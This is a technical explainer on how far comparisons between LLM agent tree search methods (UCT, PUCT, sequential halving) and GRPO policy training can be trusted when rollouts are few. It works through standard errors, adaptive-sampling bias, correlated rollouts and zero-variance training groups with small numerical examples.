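# Statistical reliability of comparisons between LLM agent search methods when rollouts are few

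## What is compared, and where chance enters

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic loop in which the agent generates an action, executes it in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), observes the outcome and refines its next step. The action might be a web search, a shell command or an edit to a file. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a scaffold, which is the code around the model that supplies its tools and keeps the conversation history. Under this definition, changing either the model or the scaffold produces a different agent.

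Researchers improve such agents in two broad ways. In tree search, the agent tries several continuations while it runs, scores them and decides which to extend, without any change to the model. Policy optimisation changes the model's weights beforehand so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely (the "policy" is whatever chooses the next action, here the model itself). Papers often compare the two on a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks, and conclude that one is better. Both kinds of method rely on random samples, often only a few, so how far to trust that conclusion is a statistical question.

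The basic unit is the rollout, one complete attempt by an agent from a given starting state to an outcome that can be given a score, called the reward. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from software repositories, a rollout starts with the unrepaired code and ends when the agent's change passes or fails automated tests. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and it comes only at the end, perhaps after dozens of steps.

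*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rewards used in search, which guide work on one problem without changing the model, from rewards used in training, which change the model's weights and so affect every later problem.

### Tree search, best-of-N and GRPO

In a search tree, a node is a state the agent can return to, such as the task together with everything it has done and seen so far. A branch is one continuation from a node, and a visit is one sample that passes through it. The best-known way to grow such a tree is Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced for computer Go. According to *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025), the version for language models keeps the original four phases: selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation.

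Suppose a coding agent has a bug to fix. The root of the tree is the bug report and the untouched repository.

- Selection: the search walks down from the root, at each level taking the branch that the UCT rule favours (average reward plus a bonus for few visits), until it reaches a node with no branches.
- Expansion: the model samples several next actions from that node, the sandbox executes them, and each result becomes a new node.
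- Simulation: the agent carries on from one of the new nodes until it submits a fix and the tests run.
- Backpropagation: the reward travels back up the path. Every node on it gains a visit and updates its average. A node with one success in three visits has an average of 1/3, and a success on the fourth visit lifts it to 1/2.

The next cycle then starts from the updated averages.

*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) adapts this cycle to LLM agents. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, its search adds five children at every expansion and stops at the first success or after 50 rollouts. It also adds two steps to the classic method. The model gives each new node a provisional score before any rollout has reached an end, and after a failure it writes a short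 note on what went wrong, which is added to the prompt for later rollouts. The rollouts within one search are therefore not independent trials, because the early ones determine where the later ones start and what text is in their prompts.

Wei and colleagues give 20 to 50 rollouts as typical for agents. If 50 rollouts are spread evenly over a tree with five branches per node, each first-level branch gets ten visits and each second-level branch gets two.

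Depending on the paper, a node can be a long stretch of reasoning, a single step, or a finished solution that the search then rewrites. In *Wider or Deeper?* (Inoue, Misaki and colleagues, 2025), each node below the root holds a finished solution. A test can score it immediately, so the search needs no simulation phase.

Best-of-N sampling is much simpler. The agent makes N independent attempts from the same starting point and submits the one that looks best. The scorer that picks it is often weaker than the benchmark's own scoring. Inoue and colleagues allow for this by having their search rely on a substitute, such as the public test cases, when the real ones are hidden.

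The training method that recurs in this literature is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the current model produces a group of outputs. Each output receives a reward, which the algorithm compares with the group average. Training then shifts the weights so that outputs above the average become more likely and those below it less likely, and the process repeats with fresh samples from the updated model. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 outputs per question. Agent rollouts are long and compute-intensive, so their groups are smaller. *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) draws eight per question, and *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) draws four by default.

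As that last title suggests, some methods are hybrids. Ji and colleagues grow a tree during training by generating a few complete rollouts, picking random intermediate steps and continuing afresh from there. Because the branches share their beginnings, the same budget yields about one and a half times as many samples. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes three more hybrids, TreeRL, TreePO and BFS-PO, which branch where the model's next-token prediction is most uncertain (a token is a word or piece of a word).

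In TreeFlex, by contrast, the agent still searches a tree when it faces a new task, and each entire search counts as one rollout in the GRPO group. Methods therefore don't divide cleanly into search and training, so a comparison has to specify which methods use a tree at training time, at run time or both.

### One run per task

A run is one pass of a complete method over the benchmark, including all the sampling inside its search. A single-rollout comparison, as the phrase is used here, gives each method one run, so that each task yields one scored outcome per method, and then compares the totals. For a trained policy, that outcome comes from one attempt at the task. For a tree search, the name is a little misleading, since the search may use 50 rollouts to produce a single pass or fail. The phrase also has a separate use, for training methods that draw one rollout per prompt, such as those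 in *SAPO* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) and *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025).

Bjarnason and colleagues observe that most researchers run an agent exactly once per task and publish the fraction solved as pass@1. Strictly, pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and the published fraction is an estimate of it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) counts a result as a single run if the agent attempted each task once under one set of surrounding conditions, however many tasks the benchmark contains. In one of its examples, one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks, while a single task contributed an advantage of 0.300. There were no repeated runs, so nobody could tell how stable that lead was.

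In an early comparison of search with training, Zhou and colleagues tested their tree search on only 50 shopping instructions in WebShop, a simulated online store. It succeeded on 19 of them, or 38%, so each success added two percentage points to the rate. The same table lists success rates of 28.7% for an agent trained by imitation and reinforcement learning and 45.0% for a fine-tuned model. A single pass over 50 instructions cannot produce 28.7%, so that figure must come from a different set of instructions or from several passes, and chance affects it by a different amount than it affects the 38%.

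### Four places where chance enters

Chance enters at the smallest scale when a search samples actions at a node. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens and draws from them, so the same prompt can lead to different continuations. The five actions sampled at a node are a tiny fraction of those possible, and a branch's average reward after two or three visits depends heavily on which continuations the model happened to produce. Training has the same problem when an update uses only four or eight rollouts.

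The outcome of a whole run also varies, and the same method may succeed on a task one time and fail the next. A method therefore has some probability of success on each task, and an observed pass or fail is one draw with that probability. Bjarnason and colleagues found that this variation persists even when the temperature (the parameter that controls how widely the model samples) is set to zero. They point to floating-point arithmetic, parallel processing, the way servers batch requests, and the environment the agent acts in.

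Policy optimisation adds another source of chance, the training seed, meaning one independent repetition of the whole training. Each repetition of the same recipe samples different rollouts, makes different updates and produces a different model. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) notes that deep reinforcement learning had this problem years ago, when variance within the methods made reported improvements hard to interpret. A lucky seed can raise the score on many tasks at once, so adding tasks or running the same trained model again does not average that luck away. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they trained each configuration once, so their significance tests cover the sampling of questions but not the variation between trainings. This variation does not arise when searching on a fixed, publicly released model, so it affects only one side of the comparison.

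The last source of chance is the choice of tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows why this matters even for models with no randomness. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. With a different but equally good set of 100 questions, either count could easily move by five, so a lead of two is weak evidence that the second model is better.

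Task noise can be ignored when only performance on those particular tasks matters, as in Wang's example of a driving test with a published list of questions. But most benchmarks are used to represent a wider range of tasks.

### Noise in the method and noise in its measurement

Chance inside a search is part of the method, unlike chance from the run, the seed and the tasks. For example, a tree search may abandon a good branch because its first two visits happened to fail. The method's success probability at that budget already reflects such accidents. Allowing more rollouts per branch makes them less frequent, but the result is a different method with a different success probability. Repeating the whole run gives a more precise estimate of the success probability without changing it.

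If an agent solves a task 30% of the time, the average over five runs still has an expected value of 30%, with less noise than a single run. If the agent instead makes five attempts and submits a correct one whenever there is one, its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Both procedures use five rollouts, but the first estimates the agent's success probability, while the second builds a stronger agent. Wang notes more generally that averaging over repeated predictions keeps the mean, whereas majority voting changes it.

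The TreeFlex results show the effect on real data. Li and colleagues sampled their trained system eight times on each of 150 research questions. Single samples averaged 48.8% accuracy. A majority vote over the eight answers was right on 53.9% of the questions, and at least one of the eight was right on 66.0%, a measure called pass@8 (the stricter pass^8 requires all eight to be right). All three figures are correct and come from the same samples, but it would be a mistake to compare one method's 66.0% with another method's single-attempt score.

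### The quantity of interest

What a comparison should estimate, then, is a difference between success probabilities. Write pᵢ for the chance that tree search solves task i in one run, and qᵢ for the chance that the trained policy does. The quantity of interest is

D = the average of (pᵢ − qᵢ) over the tasks.

Suppose search has a 90% chance of passing one task where the policy has 60%, and a 20% chance of passing another where the policy has 40%. The differences are +30 and −20 points, so D over the two tasks is +5 points. Search is better on average but worse on the second task. A single run shows only whether each method passed or failed each task, not these probabilities. Miller writes the score on a task as its expected value plus a random part that averages zero, and one run gives only the sum.

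D also needs a stated budget, because pᵢ changes with the number of rollouts the search may use. Inoue and colleagues, for example, cap their methods at 128 model calls per task. Wei and colleagues want papers to report calls to the main model, the resources used to score intermediate states and verify answers, and the elapsed time. An evaluator also has to decide what D covers, because a claim about one trained model on these tasks is much easier to support than a claim about a training recipe on tasks of this type.

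The calculations use an invented example, a benchmark of 50 tasks. Researchers run a tree search once on each task, at a fixed budget, and it solves 22 (44%). They train a policy once, run it once on each of the same tasks, and it solves 18 (36%). The question is whether this eight-point lead means search is better. If search had solved two fewer tasks and the policy two more, they would have tied at 20. The totals also don't show how many tasks both methods solved.

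## What a few visits can tell a search about a branch

A tree search often chooses which branch to explore using averages from ten or fewer visits per branch. Basic probability shows how far such an average can be from the branch's true quality.

### The error in a branch's average

Let p be the success rate of a branch, meaning the share of rollouts from it that would pass if the search could run them without limit. A single rollout gives a reward X of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its mean is p, and because X² = X, its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). Adding up n independent rollouts multiplies the variance by n, and dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n². The average therefore has variance p(1 − p)/n, and

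standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a branch that succeeds with probability p = 0.3, the standard error of the average is 0.46 after one visit, 0.23 after four, 0.14 after ten and 0.06 after fifty. In practice p is unknown, and using the observed average in its place gives a poor estimate of the standard error after only a few visits. After two failures, the average and the estimated standard error are both 0, yet a branch with p = 0.3 fails twice in a row 49% of the time.

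Suppose two branches have success rates of 0.3 and 0.2. After one visit each, the better branch leads if it passes and the other fails, which has probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. It trails with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The remaining 62% are ties, and in nearly all of them both branches fail. The rows for four and ten visits use the same binomial arithmetic, and the last row uses a normal approximation.

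| Visits to each branch | Better branch leads | Better branch trails | Tie | Right choice if a coin settles ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 14% | 62% | 55% |
| 4 | 47% | 22% | 31% | 62% |
| 10 | 60% | 22% | 18% | 69% |
| 50 | 85% | 10% | 5% | 88% |

The worse branch is more likely to have the higher average after four visits than after one, because the extra visits break ties, sometimes in favor of the worse branch. Even after ten visits, a search that chooses the branch with the higher average picks the worse one about three times in ten.

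The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √((0.21 + 0.16)/n). For the better branch to lead 95% of the time, the gap has to be about 1.645 times that error, which requires roughly 100 visits per branch. Whatever the two success rates are, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the chance of the worse branch tying or leading is at most exp(−n × gap²). To guarantee that this chance stays below 5%, each branch needs ln(20)/gap² visits, which is 300 for a gap of 0.1, 1,200 for a gap of 0.05, and 75 for a gap of 0.2.

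The same inverse square appears when a search must find the best path through the whole tree. Qin, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Agentic Memory for GUI Agent*, analyse a search over a map of app screens and prove a bound on the visits each node needs for the search to recover the best path. The main term of the bound is 32(K − 1)c² ln(Hn/δ)/gap², where K is the number of branches, c the exploration constant of the search rule, H the number of steps, n the number of visits and δ the permitted chance of failure. With two branches, c = 1 and a gap of 0.1, the factor in front of the logarithm is 3,200. The bound is far too cautious for planning a search, but it confirms how the number of visits needed grows as branches become more alike.

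### UCT by hand

A search doesn't have to visit all branches equally. It can give more visits to those that look promising, and UCT is the standard rule for doing so. Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced it in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), adapting ideas from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to divide plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Tabei (2026), in *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse Under Fixed LLM Budgets*, uses it for searches of 30 model calls, in this form:

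score of a branch = W/n + c × √(ln N / n).

W is the total reward the branch has earned, n its number of visits, N the number of visits to the node above it, and c the exploration constant, which Tabei sets to √2. The second term, the bonus, shrinks as the branch gains visits and grows slowly as the search visits other branches. An unvisited branch has an infinite score, so every branch gets one visit before any gets a second. The code breaks ties at random.

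Suppose a node has three branches. A has a true success rate of 30%, and B and C have 20% each. In the forced first round, B happens to succeed, while A and C fail. Every later visit fails, which is common at these rates.

| Visit | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Branch visited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | infinite | infinite | infinite | A, B, C once each | fail, pass, fail |
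| 4 | 1.48 | 2.48 | 1.48 | B | fail |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.68 | 1.67 | B | fail |
| 6 | 1.79 | 1.37 | 1.79 | A (coin toss) | fail |
| 7 | 1.34 | 1.43 | 1.89 | C | fail |
| 8 | 1.40 | 1.47 | 1.40 | B | fail |

Because of one lucky success, B has received four of the eight visits, while A, the best branch, has received two. B also has the highest average, at 1/4, so a search that stopped here would choose it. Such a start is not unusual. After the forced round, the only branch with a success is one of the two worse branches 22% of the time and A 19% of the time. In 45% of cases, no branch has had a success.

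At the sixth visit, A and C have identical records, so the search picks between them at random. If the code always took the first branch in its list instead, the choice would depend on the order in which the model proposed the branches. At the fifth visit, B leads by only about 0.01, and a small change to the formula can reverse that. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses ln(N + 1) instead of ln N in the bonus. B then scores 1.77 and the others 1.79, so the visit goes to A or C.

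The exploration constant matters more. With c = 0.2, all five visits after the forced round go to B, even though all five fail. With c = 0, the search never leaves B, because one success keeps a branch's average above zero however often it fails afterwards. With c = 5, the eight visits split three, three and two, almost as if the search ignored rewards. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT finds the best choice in the long run, but eight visits are far too few for that result to apply. Here the constant largely determines which branches get enough visits to be judged fairly.

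In language, unlike in board games, two branches can contain the same idea in different words, and UCT counts their visits separately. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a search had visited one solution by algebraic substitution eight times. A rewording of that solution and a different approach had one visit each, so UCT gave both the same bonus. They prove that if every inferior idea appears in m equivalent versions, the reward lost to exploring inferior branches is, in the long run, m times what it would be if those versions shared a visit count.

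Their remedy uses the model's internal representations to estimate a visit count that similar states share. Each time the search passes through a state, the method assigns it a new list of random +1s and −1s and trains a small network to predict that list. For a state seen n times, the best prediction is the average of its n lists. The squares of that prediction's entries average 1/n, so the method can estimate the count from the size of the prediction. Similar states get similar predictions and therefore share their counts. Replacing the ordinary counts with these estimates at run time, with the trained models held fixed, raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.79 points for one model and 2.71 for another.

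### Rollouts that share a beginning

The standard error above assumes independent rollouts. Rollouts through the same node share a history, so when the search estimates the value of a branch higher up, that shared history counts as a single draw, no matter how many leaves are below it.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a branch has a success rate of 30% because three in ten of the possible next steps always lead to success and the other seven always lead to failure. If the search samples one next step and runs ten rollouts from it, either all ten will pass or all ten will fail, so they give no more information about the branch than one rollout would.

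Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIPO*, a method for training question-answering agents on trees of rollouts, borrow a formula from survey sampling for the cases in between. If N leaves fall into clusters of sizes m₁, m₂ and so on, and two leaves in the same cluster have correlation ρ, then

effective number of leaves = N / (1 + ρ(Σm²/N − 1)).

With 20 leaves in five clusters of four and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 8. If the search instead puts twelve leaves in one cluster and two in each of the other four, the effective number drops to about 4.4. A search that concentrates on promising regions therefore loses independent evidence about the nodes above them, even as it adds leaves.

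A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Across 512 training trees, Fu and colleagues estimated 0.385 for leaves that share their first step, rising to 0.594 for those that share four, though the latter estimate has a wide interval (0.41 to 0.77). They don't use these figures to calculate an effective number for real trees, because the formula assumes cluster sizes are fixed in advance and independent of the rewards.

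Some agents also create dependence between separate branches. Tabei's prompts include recent proposals and their outcomes from anywhere in the tree, and Zhou and colleagues similarly add notes on past failures. A misleading record can push several branches in the same wrong direction, and a formula that accounts only for shared prefixes leaves out this effect.

### How the search biases its own averages

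Correlation makes an average noisier without shifting it to one side. Choosing where to go next from the rewards already seen does shift it.

Suppose a branch has a success rate of 30%, and a search visits it a second time only if the first visit succeeds. The first visit fails with probability 0.7, and the average then stays at 0. If the first visit succeeds, the second leaves the average at 1 (probability 0.3) or 1/2 (probability 0.7). The expected average is therefore 0.3 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195, well below the true 0.3. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains that a lucky start leads to more samples, which pull the average back towards the true value, while an unlucky start leads to fewer, so the average stays low. Branch A in the trace had an unlucky start of this kind.

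Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an exact expression for a fixed branch:

bias = −Cov(average, visits) / E[visits].

Any rule that gives a branch more visits when its results are better, such as UCT's bandit rule, therefore biases the average downward. In the small example, the covariance is 0.1365 and the expected number of visits is 1.3, so the bias is −0.1365/1.3 = −0.105, which equals 0.195 − 0.3.

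They also show that the 2017 result does not apply to every kind of adaptive data. Stopping after a success has the opposite effect, inflating the average. If a search samples a branch with a 30% success rate until its first success, the branch's expected average is 0.52. Picking the branch with the highest average also inflates that branch's score. A search that does all of these things can overstate or understate a branch's success rate.

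The bias is most serious in training, where node values determine which actions a model learns to repeat. *OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng et al., 2026) distinguishes it from a simpler counting error. If a tree continues one beginning in three ways and the training update sums all three, the later steps count three times as much as in ordinary rollouts. Weighting each continuation by one third corrects this. In a test on a language model, adding fifteen continuations without weights raised the relative bias of the update from 0.125 to 0.488, while with weights it stayed between 0.122 and 0.126.

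Lu and colleagues' proof that weighting works requires the search to choose its branching points before it has any results from them. Random branching, as in the trees of Ji and colleagues, meets that condition. If the search instead branches where the observed rewards look informative, the proof no longer applies, and Lu and colleagues can only bound the remaining bias. Their bound grows with the share of trees that the search expands.

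SIPO shows that the bias can appear even when a search doesn't look at rewards. Its trees start with ten rollouts and then grow in two rounds of six, for 22 leaves per question. In each round, the method picks existing steps with high surprisal, meaning the model considered them improbable, and samples a fresh alternative to each from the point just before it. Although the old and fresh steps start from the same place, the old steps scored 0.076 lower on average, with a 95% interval from 0.056 to 0.096, while pairs of fresh alternatives differed by only 0.001. Improbable steps tend to do somewhat worse, so choosing a step for its surprisal also selects for poor outcomes.

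SIPO deals with this in three ways. It standardises the surprisal scores in each round so that the penalty for revisiting the same place keeps the same weight as the model changes. It draws two fresh alternatives at three places instead of one at six, which gives comparisons free of selection with the same number of leaves. It also corrects the value of each selected step by multiplying how extreme a score of that rank is expected to be (the highest of 20 normal draws lies about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean) by the observed relation between surprisal and reward.

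Fu and colleagues compared the predicted shifts with real ones and found that the predictions had the right sign in every group but were too large overall (−0.105 predicted, −0.078 observed). The full method raised average accuracy on questions that need several facts from 42.98% to 46.58%, but each configuration was trained only once. The paired comparison of old and fresh steps, which used 1,536 pairs from 256 trees in the calibration check, is much firmer evidence than the gain in accuracy.

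### Sequential halving

UCT is designed to lose as little reward as possible while it learns, which makes sense for a gambler who pays for every play. In a search at run time, however, failed rollouts use only computation, and what matters is the branch chosen at the end. Domshlak and Feldman argue in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that UCT is therefore unlikely to be the best fit for an agent that deliberates only to choose its next action.

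Sequential halving suits that aim better. It fixes the total budget in advance, divides it equally among several rounds and drops the weaker half of the branches after each round. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with eight branches and 24 simulations. Each branch gets one simulation in the first round, the four survivors get two each in the second, and the last two get four each in the third. Those two get seven simulations each in total, compared with three under an equal split.

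Their method, ReSCALE, combines halving with Gumbel sampling, which chooses the branches for the first round. Gumbel sampling adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each branch's probability under the model and keeps the branches with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing branches in proportion to their probabilities without drawing any of them twice. The technique comes from *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel*, which reported large gains on board and video games when a program could run only a few simulations. *When Diffusion Breaks Constraints* (2025) gives the guarantee behind it, which is that the action the search selects has, on average, at least as high a value as one drawn directly from the model, even with a minimal number of simulations. The search computes this value itself, so the guarantee applies to real success only as far as the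 value is accurate.

Halving cannot make up for visits that reveal little about each branch. Suppose eight branches enter, one with a 30% success rate and seven with 20%, and the first round keeps four, judging each branch by a single pass or fail and breaking ties at random. The best branch survives that round 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the search chose survivors at random. ReSCALE avoids this weakness by scoring each new partial solution with a value network, trained beforehand on solved and unsolved examples, instead of running simulations to a pass or fail.

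Ugadiarov and colleagues tested ReSCALE against a search in the style of the game-playing program AlphaZero. Both used the same fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset.

| Tokens per problem | AlphaZero-style search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|
| 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |

The older search got worse with more computation. In its failed trees, a few branches had received most of the visits, and the final choice favoured the most visited branch. In a separate test with 50 simulations and three seeds, removing sequential halving lowered ReSCALE's score by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7. ReSCALE had no advantage at the smallest budget, and the same was true on Game24, a puzzle in which four numbers must combine to make 24. These results suggest that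 halving mainly prevents a larger budget from being wasted.

### A judged value in place of rollouts

A value network or an LLM judge can give a branch a graded score from one evaluation, without running the task to completion. A trained network also uses what it learned from thousands of other problems, which is more than ten rollouts on the current one can provide. The drawback is bias. The average of independent rollouts approaches the true success rate as their number grows, but a judge that overrates confident-sounding plans will still overrate them on the hundredth evaluation.

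According to Qin and colleagues, learned values keep the branches in the right order as long as their bias is less than half the gap between the best branch and the next. Bias below that limit still increases the number of visits the search needs, because the gap in the formula for visits shrinks by twice the bias. With a true gap of 0.1 and a bias of 0.03, the effective gap is 0.04 and the main term of the bound grows about sixfold. Once the bias exceeds 0.05, more visits no longer guarantee the right order.

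Some searches also amplify a judge's errors. In *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026), a prompted LLM judge scores each node, and the search picks nodes with probabilities proportional to those scores raised to a power that increases as the budget runs out. With the full budget left, nodes scored 0.6 and 0.4 have a 60% and a 40% chance of being picked. With a quarter left, the higher-scoring node has an 84% chance if the power is one over the remaining share of the budget. This helps if the scores are right, but if the judge has overrated a node, the search becomes more likely to use its remaining budget there.

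Evaluation also uses computation that could have been used for more rollouts. Wei and colleagues suggest allocating 20 to 30% of the total to it. They report that when a judge's scores correlate only weakly with correctness, additional search can lower accuracy, because the search finds and exploits whatever the judge overrates.

### Why noisy values don't always ruin a search

A search with two to ten visits per branch need not perform badly, partly because a wrong choice does the least harm when the difference between branches is hardest to detect. Choosing a branch with a 20% success rate over one with a 30% rate lowers the chance of success on the next rollout by ten percentage points. Choosing a 10% branch over an 80% one would lower it by seventy points, but after four visits to each, the better branch has more successes 98% of the time.

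The model itself also supplies information that doesn't depend on visits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes PUCT, a relative of UCT that multiplies each branch's bonus by the probability the model gives that branch:

score = average + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Suppose c = 1, the model gives three branches probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first visit goes to the most probable branch, and every visit fails. Of the first seven visits, PUCT makes six to the most probable branch, one to the next and none to the last, whereas UCT would split them three, two and two. If the model's probabilities are good, PUCT makes most of its visits to promising branches even while its averages are uninformative. But if the only solution lies in the 10% branch, a short search may never try it, since PUCT doesn't force a first visit to each branch.

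A reliable final check also helps. When a coding agent can run the real tests, the search needs only one passing rollout, so it can still succeed even if it ranks its branches incorrectly and misdirects some visits.

In one ReSCALE comparison, search helped despite imperfect values. Best-of-N with 32 attempts, scored by the same value network, reached 53.4% on GSM8K and 54.1% on Game24. The AlphaZero-style search reached 56.0% and 74.4% at the smallest budget, using fewer tokens than Best-of-N. In *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026), however, a version of the adaptive search by Inoue and colleagues did worse than repeated sampling at budgets of 10,000 to 30,000 tokens.

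Noisy nodes make a search's success depend heavily on its budget and settings. The AlphaZero-style search beats Best-of-N on GSM8K by more than three points at the middle budget but only matches it at the largest. On Game24, accuracy at the smallest budget had a standard deviation of 12 points across settings such as tree width and depth, compared with one point at the middle budget. That spread comes from changing the settings, so it doesn't measure how much results vary between runs of the same search. But those results can vary too, because each run redraws the first few visits at every node. If the only workable fix for a bug lies under branch A, an early success there can bring the visits needed to find it. In another run, a misleading early result under branch B can use up the budget first, so the same method passes the task in one run and fails it in the other.

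## What happens when every sampled reward is zero

On a hard task, every early visit to a branch or every rollout in a training group may fail. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, all n rollouts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

A series of failures still rules out high success rates. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

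If p were higher than this, n failures out of n would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Rollouts, all failures | Chance of this if p = 0.1 | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 53% |
| 8 | 43% | 31% |
| 16 | 19% | 17% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 6% |

Four failures in four rollouts are compatible with a branch that never succeeds and with one that succeeds half the time. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a method needs 29 rollouts if each succeeds with probability 0.1, and 299 if that probability is 0.01.

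Extra rollouts help less when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks have a 20% success rate and the other half are impossible, for an average of 10%. With 16 rollouts per task, 51% of tasks yield no successes, compared with 19% if every task had a 10% success rate.

### A search without a success

When every reward is zero, a branch's UCT score consists only of the bonus for few visits, so the least visited branch always scores highest and the search takes the branches in turn. The exploration constant, which matters a lot after one lucky success, has no effect here because it multiplies every score equally. After ten failures across five branches, each branch has two visits and an average reward of zero. If the search has to commit to one branch at that point, the choice depends on a random tie-break or the order in which the branches are listed.

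When every sampled reward is zero, PUCT gives most visits to the branch the model initially preferred. A search that then picks the most visited branch uses its budget to return the model's first choice. Searches guided by a value network or a judge still have graded scores for comparing branches.

### Training groups with no signal

In GRPO, each rollout has an advantage, a number that sets how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that rollout. For rollout i, with reward rᵢ, it is

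Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If all the rewards are zero, the numerator is zero for every rollout. The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator or set the advantage to zero directly. Either way, the group teaches the model nothing. The same happens when every rollout succeeds, so a group of size G carries no signal with probability

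p^G + (1 − p)^G.

If each rollout independently has probability p of earning a nonzero reward, all the rewards in a group of eight are zero 43% of the time at p = 0.1 and less than 1% of the time at p = 0.5. Such groups are usually called zero-variance groups.

Groups in which every reward is zero can also weaken what the model learns from other groups. Zhai and Wang (2026) point out in *Selective Rollout* that the update averages over all rollouts in the batch. If half of the rollouts have an advantage of zero, the update is half as large as it would be if those rollouts were left out.

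Zero-variance groups are common. Zhai and Wang sampled 100 groups of eight in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and found that 25 contained only failures and 14 only successes. Small models can do much worse before this training. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled a 1.5-billion-parameter model on several long tasks. It failed in 96.5% of rollouts, and 85.6% of its groups had no successes.

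Groups also have zero variance when the model solves a task on every attempt, so a high share of them does not always mean the tasks are too hard. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools. Only about 20% of prompts gave a training signal, and the model already solved many of the others every time. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) report that the zero-variance share in a mathematics training run with groups of eight rose from 53.6% early on to 61.8% late. They count all-correct and all-wrong groups together, so part of that rise could come from problems the model had mastered.

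The share falls only slowly as groups get larger. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on competition-style mathematics and measured shares of 62%, 48%, 37% and 31% with 4, 8, 16 and 32 rollouts per problem. Before training, the model had failed all eight attempts on 34.3% of the problems and passed all eight on 17.1%. Doubling the group size does little to produce a mix of passes and failures on problems that the model almost always fails or almost always solves.

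### One success among many failures

When a group of mostly failed rollouts contains a success, GRPO gives that success a large weight. With pass-or-fail rewards, the advantage of a success is √(failures/successes). One success in 16 therefore has an advantage of √15 ≈ 3.87, while each of the 15 failures has −0.26. In a group with eight successes and eight failures, the advantages are 1 and −1.

This is useful if the success came from a rare piece of good reasoning. But Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that a lucky guess gets the same weight. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. Even in a mathematics training set with free-form answers, they found 56% of the problems had answers from a limited set, such as whole numbers between −10 and 10. A search agent can also reach the right answer after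 several pointless searches, and training then reinforces those searches along with the useful ones.

Their remedy gives every success the same weight. With it, a 0.5-billion-parameter model averaged 36.6% accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.2% with GRPO. The best alternative, a GRPO variant called DAPO that discards zero-variance groups, came close at 36.3%.

The danger is also smaller than it appears from the figure of 3.87. Koyluoglu proves that the sum of the absolute advantages in a group is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. By that measure, a group with one success in 16 has about half the total influence of an evenly split group.

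Rare successes make training depend more on chance. At a success rate of p = 0.02 per rollout, only 15% of groups of eight rollouts contain a success. If training tries each such task only once or twice, a repeat of the training run will learn from a different set of tasks.

### How much uninformative groups matter

*Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tracks two GRPO variants through training. At each checkpoint, it records the share of problems with no successful rollout and each variant's test score as a fraction of the better variant's score. The correlation between the two measures was −0.86. A better model will have fewer problems where every rollout fails anyway, so this correlation does not show that all-fail groups cause poor performance.

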